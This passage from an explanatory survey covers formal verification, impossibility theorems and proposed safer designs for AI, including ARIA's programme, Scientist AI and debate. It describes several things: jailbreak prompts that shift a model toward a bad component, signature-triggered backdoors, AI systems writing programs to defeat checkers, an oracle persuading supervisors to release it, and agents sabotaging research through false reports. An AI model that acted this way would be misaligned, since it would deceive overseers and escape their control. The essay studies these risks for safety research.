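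Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would put proofs throughout the economy. Processors would run only software that carried a proof that it met its specification. DNA synthesisers and drones would require proofs too, so that a terrorist with an AGI would be stopped at several points. Most deployed systems would run ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI would then translate what they had learned into code. They worry that a system might need to be an AGI already to translate its own knowledge, in which case the method could come too late. They hope that a second AI system could do it instead by studying the first one's network.

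The 2024 paper, which both men co-wrote, is more cautious. It presents guaranteed safe AI as one approach to use alongside others, such as testing, and says there may be other ways to get a guarantee.

### What people have verified

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). In 2009 its developers finished proving that its roughly 9,000 lines of code met their specification, after about 20 person-years of work. At the same rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's plan for ARIA's research programme, reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American military project, including on a crewed helicopter.

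Proofs about neural networks have covered much smaller claims. One version of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks. In 2017 Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University checked whether these networks followed several rules. They proved, for instance, that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and they found that another network broke one of the rules.

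Each network has 300 hidden units, and for any given input each unit is either on or off. That allows 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out enormous groups of them at once. The proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that the aircraft will not collide would also require a world model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond.

Verification tools have improved since then. In 2022 an annual competition for them included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. A frontier model with a trillion weights would still be about 7,000 times the size of that classifier. The difference in what people want to prove may matter more than the difference in size. For the classifier, the tools had to prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture would not change its label. Nobody knows how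 to write "never helps anyone build a weapon" as a similar condition on a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Interpretability might help by making proofs shorter. The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, but there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. In 2024, researchers studied tiny networks that picked the largest number from a short list. Understanding how the networks worked let the researchers prove limits on how often the networks erred without checking most of the inputs. The shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, however, and the approach is still far from working on a chatbot.

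### Proofs written by AI

Most of the cost of seL4 was human labour, and AI is beginning to do that work. Proving suits AI well because a checker will reject any wrong proofs it proposes, so mistakes do little harm. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI systems could prove 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. In November 2025 *Nature* published a paper on a system that writes formal proofs for olympiad-level mathematics problems.

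In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says fast AI progress changed his funding plans. He had intended to fund a team to develop AI for this kind of work, but every frontier model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected, and he came to think ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

The evidence is thinner for the large programs that people use every day. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove such software and hardware correct, including code on millions of Android devices. Proofs have become much harder as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to overcome this problem. This is reasonable to expect, but the projects have not yet shown that AI can do it.

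Making proofs easier to produce does not make specifications more accurate. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the AI system can prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Sorting is simple enough that most programmers would notice the omission, but few people could be sure of noticing a similar one in a specification for running a hospital.

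In the formula for total risk, making proofs easier to produce reduces p and the chance of a wrong implementation, but leaves the chances of a wrong world model and a wrong specification largely unchanged. Ammann therefore expects that people will have to place more and more of their trust in specifications and assumptions, and her programme funds tools for auditing them. AI can also help audit specifications by suggesting cases they miss, but a checker cannot confirm that the AI has suggested them all.

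### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

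Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that no model matches the world perfectly. She replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, but it needs to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The refrigerator's world model, for example, allows the temperature to rise by anything from 0 to 0.3 degrees every minute, so a proof based on it still holds if the actual rise is always exactly 0.1.

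A cautious model works for refrigerators because the safe range is wide compared with the uncertainty. In biology, a model cautious enough to be sound might forbid nearly everything. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use was below a limit. If biologists cannot tell which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous, a sound model has to classify them all as dangerous, and the laboratory can make nothing new. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. Human psychology is even harder to model, and a reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation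 of it.

Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. Even if he is right, engineers can seldom calculate large-scale behaviour from that theory. Another commenter pointed out that nobody could use fundamental physics alone to predict how water freezes under pressure. A world model of a power station or a human body would therefore depend heavily on measurements and approximations.

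Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If so, the world must be predictable enough for such plans to work, and a good enough world model should be possible. But planning harm can take much less knowledge than proving safety, because an attacker needs to foresee only one route to harm, while a verifier has to exclude them all. For example, most people can predict that a lit match will set fire to dry grass, but very few could prove that a particular walk across the field will not start a fire.

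Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least requires people to write the assumptions down. This is an advantage over testing, where people may not notice what they are assuming. It makes errors easier to find, although writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true.

Monitoring provides a further defence. If someone leaves the refrigerator door open and the temperature rises by half a degree in a minute, the monitor can detect that the world model no longer applies and sound an alarm. One critic of Ammann's article remarked that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional on the world model, and monitoring reduces the risk from a wrong one. It needs time to work, though, so an alarm that could save the vaccines would be too late for a virus that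 has already spread.

Dickson also thinks the advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper lets a specification permit some probability of harm, as the one for the refrigerator does. Dickson's reading fits the 2023 paper better, since Tegmark and Omohundro write about making harmful acts provably impossible.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The 2024 paper includes a possible definition of harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver on a 40-minute route when a 30-minute one was available. The app has harmed the driver if the default journey takes 35 minutes, but not if it takes 50. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose the default. Choosing one for every piece of advice a chatbot might give would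 be an enormous task, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer their definition only as a starting point.

AI systems could instead learn a specification from people's choices. But different preferences can lead to the same choices, so even unlimited data may not reveal which preferences people have. The learned specification is also usually another neural network that nobody can interpret, which brings back much of the original problem.

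A commenter on Dickson's article argued that safety is hard to prove even in software, where every rule is known. Engineers can already prove that some programs are safe from certain kinds of attack, but proving that a program is no threat to other computers is much harder. A series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, so the proof would have to cover every database on the internet. Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

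Omohundro's answer is to design systems that people can verify. Engineers do not have to be able to verify every possible program if they can build the ones they rely on from parts that are easy to check.

### Narrow uses

The objections are much weaker for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A verifier would only have to show that the synthesiser's software and hardware refuse every sequence on a list, without predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does to the human body. The list could be incomplete, so the proof would reduce the biological risk but not set an upper limit on it.

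In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro described his own aim in similar terms, as protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against attack by AI. A commenter objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed this was a serious problem and thought the period before all AI ran on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but he does not think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that companies that built only verified tools would lose out to competitors that built general-purpose AI. Reusable proofs could lower the cost of safety, as Dalrymple and colleagues hope, but they would not make a narrow tool as useful as a general one.

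### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas so far is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Under the original plan, one group would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, a second would train AI to use the tools, and a third would apply the results to real industries. ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

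In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the main competition for the second part, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, given how fast ordinary frontier models were improving. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training AI into the tools. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple, gave a second reason for the new direction. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

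The work is starting with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. Proof is well suited to this task because software is easier to model than people or cells, and seL4 shows that verified code can withstand real attacks. A successful firewall would make these systems harder for an AI to break into, but it would not limit what a frontier model did elsewhere.

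Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. She leaves some questions open, including whether frontier models will remain steerable enough through 2030 for people to rely on their help with the proofs.

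## What the impossibility theorems show

Some researchers think mathematics proves that no reliably safe method can exist. They rely mostly on theorems about how much one computer program can determine about another. The theorems are sound, but most rule out a goal far more ambitious than keeping the probability of harm below a threshold.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs halt, meaning that they finish, and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. Suppose a program called Checker could. A programmer could then write another program, called Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then runs for ever if Checker predicts that it will halt and halts if Checker predicts that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

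In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a program could always tell whether another program would ever send an email. To find out whether program X halts, someone could write a new program that runs X with email blocked and then sends an email. The new program sends an email if and only if X halts, so the email detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word "email" appears in it.

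*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a straightforward example. A program checks each even number above 2 in turn and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved that none exists. Running the program could reveal that it is unsafe but could never prove that it is safe.

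### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Rice's argument to harm. It imagines a superintelligent machine that runs a program on data describing the state of the world. Containment, as the paper defines it, requires a control strategy that stops the machine whenever its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that can tell, for any program and any data, whether harm will follow. The paper then describes a program that runs any program X in isolation and afterwards runs a routine that harms people. This program causes harm if and only if X halts, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

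The theorem does not establish that superintelligent machines would be uncontrollable, although the Max Planck Society, whose Center for Humans and Machines took part in the work, announced it under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. A sealed computer with no outputs would harm nobody, but it does not count as containment under the theorem's definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The 2016 preprint called containment impossible in principle, whereas the published abstract limits this claim to "total containment".

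The theorem also concerns all programs, but a developer has to show only that one is safe. The seL4 microkernel is written in C, a general-purpose language, and its developers could verify it because they designed the code with the proof in mind. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on data as complex as the world.

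But a system that can run any program cannot necessarily take any action. The gate on the vaccine refrigerator would keep the temperature in range even if a superintelligence made the choices, although the superintelligence might find some other way to cause harm. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge argued similarly in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem does not rule out practical work on safety.

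### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that always answers and never approves an unsafe program, as long as it also rejects some safe ones. Linux already uses such a checker, the eBPF verifier, which admits small extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle notes that designs in which each program comes with its own proof of safety work on the same principle.

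Screening programs this way also excludes some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible toy machine with three, four or five states. The crudest rule admitted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 72 per cent with three states to 47 per cent with five. Better checkers exclude fewer safe programs. In a separate test on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, sound methods could determine whether 98 per cent of them were safe.

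Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules, so some useful programs will always go uncertified. Nobody knows how large this loss would be for a useful AI system. If a checker rejected nearly every plan that a capable AI system proposed, competitive pressure would push companies to turn the checker off.

### Programs with a time limit

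Real computers have limited memory, and people can limit how long they run. If a program may run for only an hour, anyone can find out whether it does something forbidden in that time by running it in isolation for an hour. Even without a time limit, a machine with finite memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle it is possible to determine whether it ever does something forbidden. But a machine with just one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, too many to check one by one.

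Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both right about every program and much faster than running the program. A program can run the checker on its own code and, if the verdict arrives before time is up, do the opposite. To avoid being wrong about that program, the checker must spend nearly the whole time limit on it. A faster checker has to make mistakes or sometimes decline to answer.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. These percentages do not carry over to AI systems, because the programs were random strings of instructions, whereas a capable AI system trying to get past a checker could write exactly the programs that defeat it.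 It could not fool a checker that rejects every program not proved safe, which is a good reason to accept that such a checker will also reject some harmless programs.

Similar results apply to neural networks. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal has shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers once, has a given alignment property for every input. No known method can settle every case without taking enormously longer as the network grows. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that the question is answerable for fixed finite systems but intractable in the worst case. Developers can try to avoid the worst cases by building networks that are easy to check. The theorems don't settle whether those networks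 could match frontier models, which is an engineering question.

### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build safety into a system's architecture instead of checking an arbitrary system afterwards. A developer can start with a few components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, all of which have the property.

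Melo and colleagues care most about halting. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check the output for each. Developers make an agent by connecting the network to a loop, which removes the guarantee of halting because the agent might run forever. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter or some other mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

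Since nobody can check 2^L inputs, they also propose a filter. A judge function checks each input and output together and returns true if the output is acceptable. Otherwise, the system gives a harmless default answer. Every output that leaves the system therefore meets the judge function's standard, whatever the network inside produces.

This depends on several assumptions:

- People can write a judge function that captures what they want and that a computer can evaluate. Melo and colleagues take this for granted and call it the main practical difficulty.
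- Every input has some acceptable default answer. A chatbot can decline to reply, but an AI system landing an aircraft cannot safely do nothing.
- Judging outputs separately is enough. An agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

If the output is itself a program, the judge must decide whether that program is harmful, so Rice's theorem applies again. The judge would have to reject programs it could not prove safe, or allow them to run only for a limited time. Melo and colleagues say that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, or even make the check practical to compute. Their paper refutes the claim that undecidability makes safe AI impossible, but most of the work of building safe AI would remain.

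### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

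In the simplest version of the proof, a program called G runs the AI system on G's own code. If the system outputs "halts", G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts. An accurate system cannot output "halts", because that would make its output false. It therefore outputs something else, and G halts. People who trust the system can follow this reasoning and know that G halts, so they can solve a problem that the system cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, so it applies to AI systems that check the safety of other programs.

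People have the same weakness. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" She will be wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no". If she is careful, she stays silent, and everyone else can see that the correct answer was "no". Few people would conclude from this that Alice cannot reason at a human level.

The result also depends heavily on the definition of trust, which means taking the system's accuracy as given. Someone who is only 99.9 per cent sure that the system is accurate can be about 99.9 per cent sure that G halts, but has no proof. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker accuracy requirement. Even a system whose probabilities only have to be correct to within 25 percentage points must decline to answer about some program that provably halts with at least 99 per cent probability. They acknowledge that these are worst cases and that such a system could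 still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem is a reason not to expect a perfect AI overseer, but it gives no estimate of how often a good one would fail.

### Behaviour that training makes rarer

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to present practice. It treats a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Training makes α small but not zero. A prompt changes these weights, because text that the badly behaved component would be more likely to produce is evidence that the text came from that component.

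Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence of an attacker's prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. After nine sentences, the two components are equally likely. After twelve, the bad one is a thousand times as likely, and the model will almost certainly behave badly. If training made α a million times smaller, the attacker would need only six more sentences.

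The theorem makes this precise. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component averages γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is negative. They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable by at least β per sentence, where β measures the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio (about 2.3 in the example). There is then a prompt of about

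(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Adding a protective instruction at the start, or generating several answers and choosing the best, makes the necessary prompt longer but does not remove the problem. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count against the attacker, who must write more to overcome them.

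Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and found that it began to misbehave after roughly the three sentences their theory predicted. They could not extract the model's real components, so they used a copy trained to behave badly instead. The theory's most doubtful assumption is that the model is a mixture of components. A model could learn to predict hostile text from users without becoming more likely to imitate it, and β would then shrink as the prompt grew.

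The theorem also applies only to a model with fixed weights, no outside safeguards and enough room for the prompt. A developer can limit prompt length or add a separate filter. Filters have limits too, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies those limits when filters are combined with this kind of training. Even so, the theorem helps explain why users keep finding ways around models' refusals, and it is a good reason not to rely on training alone to stop determined attackers.

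### Faults planted on purpose

Cryptographers have shown that someone who trains a model can sometimes plant a fault that nobody else can find. For example, the model might behave normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Testers without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the fault, which is designed to be practically impossible. For some simple kinds of model, the person who trains it can hide the fault even from people who read all the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

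These results concern deliberate sabotage and do not show that ordinary training produces such faults. They matter most to someone who downloads a model from a stranger. A company that trains its own model can control and record who has access to training, which gives it evidence that inspecting the finished model cannot provide.

### Yampolskiy's conclusion

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results, including some conjectures, and sorts them into five kinds by the source of the obstacle: the limits of deduction, generalising beyond limited data, causes that produce identical evidence, conflicting goals, and a lack of computing power. Arrow's theorem in economics, which says that no voting system can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, is an example of conflicting goals.

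The survey includes some weak results. One is Roman Yampolskiy's own earlier proof that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence, which relies on self-defeating orders like "disobey this order". Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same argument would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. They conclude that nobody can prove AI 100 per cent safe, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

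Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws a stronger conclusion in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. Courthouse News quotes a passage in which he describes "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe". His publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports his view that developers should not build AI without proof that they can control it. Yet he also writes that a proof of whether the control problem can be solved would be the most important proof ever, which implies that nobody has one.

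His position therefore depends mainly on who should bear the burden of proof. Given the stakes, it is reasonable to expect developers to show that they can control a system before they build it. But if "proof" means certainty, no developer could meet the requirement, nor could the maker of a bridge or a vaccine. If it means strong evidence that the risk is below a threshold, the theorems do not show that the requirement is impossible to meet. Someone who wants to stop AI development can still argue that no developer has met it.

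### What each result rules out

None of these theorems sets a minimum for the probability of harm. Wolf and colleagues' theorem comes closest because it guarantees that a harmful prompt exists, but that probability also depends on whether anyone finds the prompt and what they can do with the answer.

| Result | Certainty about a system | A general-purpose checker | Low risk in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
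| Rice's theorem and the containment proof | Possible for a program built to be provable, given assumptions about the world | Ruled out if it must always answer and always be right | Not ruled out |
| Pérez-Acle on time limits | Possible, but sometimes as slow as running the program | Ruled out if it must also be fast | Not ruled out |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Not ruled out | Ruled out if people trust it and it must solve everything they can prove | Not ruled out |
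| Wolf and colleagues | Ruled out for training alone, if the mixture assumptions hold | Not addressed | Doubtful where attackers can send long prompts and there are no other safeguards |
| Planted faults | Ruled out for inspection alone, in some models | Ruled out for finding every planted fault in reasonable time | Not ruled out if the developer controls the training |

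## Designs meant to be safer than today's agents

No theorem rules out AI systems whose safety is easier to argue for, and researchers have proposed several approaches. These include building an AI system without goals, training AI systems by having them debate each other, replacing a general agent with many narrow tools, and using AI to do the safety research.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and a dozen co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", which would model the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. They hoped researchers could use it to help build even smarter AI safely, a job they considered particularly dangerous to give to agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

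The core of the design is a predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 5 per cent. Ordinary language models also calculate probabilities, but of the next piece of text. People who lie, flatter and fear death wrote much of the text these models learn to continue, so the models may learn to behave in the same ways. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two changes to training meant to prevent this.

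One change is to the dataset, which records measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as something that somebody said. If a manufacturer claims that its drug is safe, the dataset records only the claim, who made it and when. The predictor has to treat the drug's safety as an unknown and estimate it from everything that the drug's safety would help to explain, such as trial results and patients' complaints, rather than imitate the manufacturer.

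The other change is that training never depends on the effects of the predictor's answers, a property LawZero calls consequence-invariance. A footballer who wants to predict a match correctly can predict that his own team will lose and then play badly. Similarly, an AI system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make forecasts that cause what they predict, as a forecast of a bank run can. Scientist AI's training score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Its developers are also not allowed to choose between two trained versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out in use.

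Separate software decides which answers to release. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm would be with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if it adds too much risk. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. Because the software judges answers by added risk, it could release a dangerous answer that the user would probably get from another model anyway, which is the usual weakness of marginal risk.

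### The argument that a dangerous predictor is unlikely

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit the chance that training produces a predictor with hidden aims. They consider only harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers, such as repeatedly calling the steps of a plot safe. Their theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

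If predictors were drawn at random and grouped by how well they fit the training target, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that predictors rarely make coordinated errors by chance. If a plot needs 30 false answers, and a random predictor has an independent one in ten chance of giving each, only one in 10^30 such predictors would give them all. The argument for a small C is that training doesn't reward harm, so it gives no direct advantage to dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones.

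These arguments are reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on C without deriving one, and nobody has measured R or C. My invented figure for R also treats the errors as independent, whereas a predictor with a hidden aim would make correlated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an aim would either appear in the explanations the system writes for its predictions or reduce its accuracy. They concede that checking the explanations could miss internal representations the system never puts into words.

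The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor. The paper states what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm. That may be a large gap, because the safety argument depends on the software separating them correctly across most of what people have written.

### Refusing an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

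A predictor can be honest and still not know which theory of the world is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues designed a guardrail for this situation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guardrail keeps every theory that fits the data well enough and refuses an action if any of them assigns that action too high a probability of harm.

Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes raising a reactor's temperature, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm. The guardrail started with three equally plausible theories and has updated their probabilities using the plant's records.

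| Theory | Probability given the records | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction is stable | 70% | 0.1% |
| The reaction is slightly unstable | 25% | 2% |
| An impurity could make the reaction run away | 5% | 40% |

A simple guardrail would take the weighted average of the three predictions, which is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 40, or about 2.6 per cent. The guardrail would therefore allow the action.

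The cautious guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes the theory itself. The impurity theory has a probability of 5 per cent and brings the running total to 100 per cent. With α at 0.04, it needs at least 4 per cent, so the guardrail keeps it and blocks the action because the theory predicts a 40 per cent chance of harm. With α at 0.1, the theory would need 10 per cent, so the guardrail would drop it. It would then allow the action, because the highest chance of harm predicted by the remaining theories is 2 per cent.

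A smaller α therefore means more caution and a stronger guarantee. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the chance that the guardrail ever drops the true theory is at most δ. As long as the guardrail keeps the true theory, it never underestimates the risk. In the example, the true theory started at one in three, so an α of 0.04 gives a guarantee of about 88 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent would need an α below about 0.0033.

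The real world allows far more than three theories. If the true one started with a probability of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee would need an α below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to keep some very strange theories, and for almost any action, one of them might predict disaster. The guarantee also fails if the true theory is not on the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Pulling a lever gives a reward, but the machine explodes if the reward is too high. The agent has up to 25 pulls to learn which levers are dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail refused almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With a large α, the agent often died. With values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths. The extra caution had no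 clear benefit over simple averaging, even in a toy world with at most 1,024 theories, where a computer can check them all.

The paper lists six open problems, including overcaution. Another is that a learned guardrail makes mistakes, and an agent that proposes many actions might find ones that the guardrail wrongly approves.

### LawZero's results so far

LawZero's main results are theoretical. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero's research page also includes an experiment on existing open models, which could tell, often perfectly, which sentence researchers had disturbed inside the network. This result raises the possibility that a model could notice when it is in training, but it is not evidence that Scientist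 AI works.

LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Later that month the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). Bengio has since told CBS News that LawZero now has shorter-term goals, and that it wants to show that developers can train AI in a way that doesn't almost always teach it to cheat (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

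Scale is a serious obstacle. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need a predictor as capable as the best commercial models. It hopes a smaller demonstration will persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for the full-scale version.

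### Turning a predictor into an agent

Many customers want an AI system that books the flight, not one that estimates the chance that a booking would succeed. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio disputes that people need agents to get AI's benefits. He has a good point about scientific research, where people often lack reliable predictions. But he accepts that most leading companies are still betting on agents because of commercial pressure, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

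Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule this out. They would put any necessary agency in ordinary code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking each action. Such an agent would be easier to oversee than today's because its goal would be written down. But someone who stole the predictor could write a different goal and remove the guardrail.

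A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers one that aims to escape and might persuade its supervisors to release it. One remedy it proposes is to restrict the system to a short list of answers that people already believe are safe. A doctor could use such a system to choose among ten approved treatments, but not to devise a new one.

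### Training by debate

A different approach keeps the agent and tries to make it honest. When people cannot easily judge an AI system's work, human feedback may reward convincing mistakes. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable model did much better on difficult questions than the model alone or people without it.

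In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If one claims that a 10,000-line program is safe, the other can point to the line that deletes the user's files, so the judge only has to understand that line. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so that training the systems to win would also train them to be honest.

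Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute turned this hope into an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They consider an agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Their argument has four main claims:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate gives mostly honest answers.
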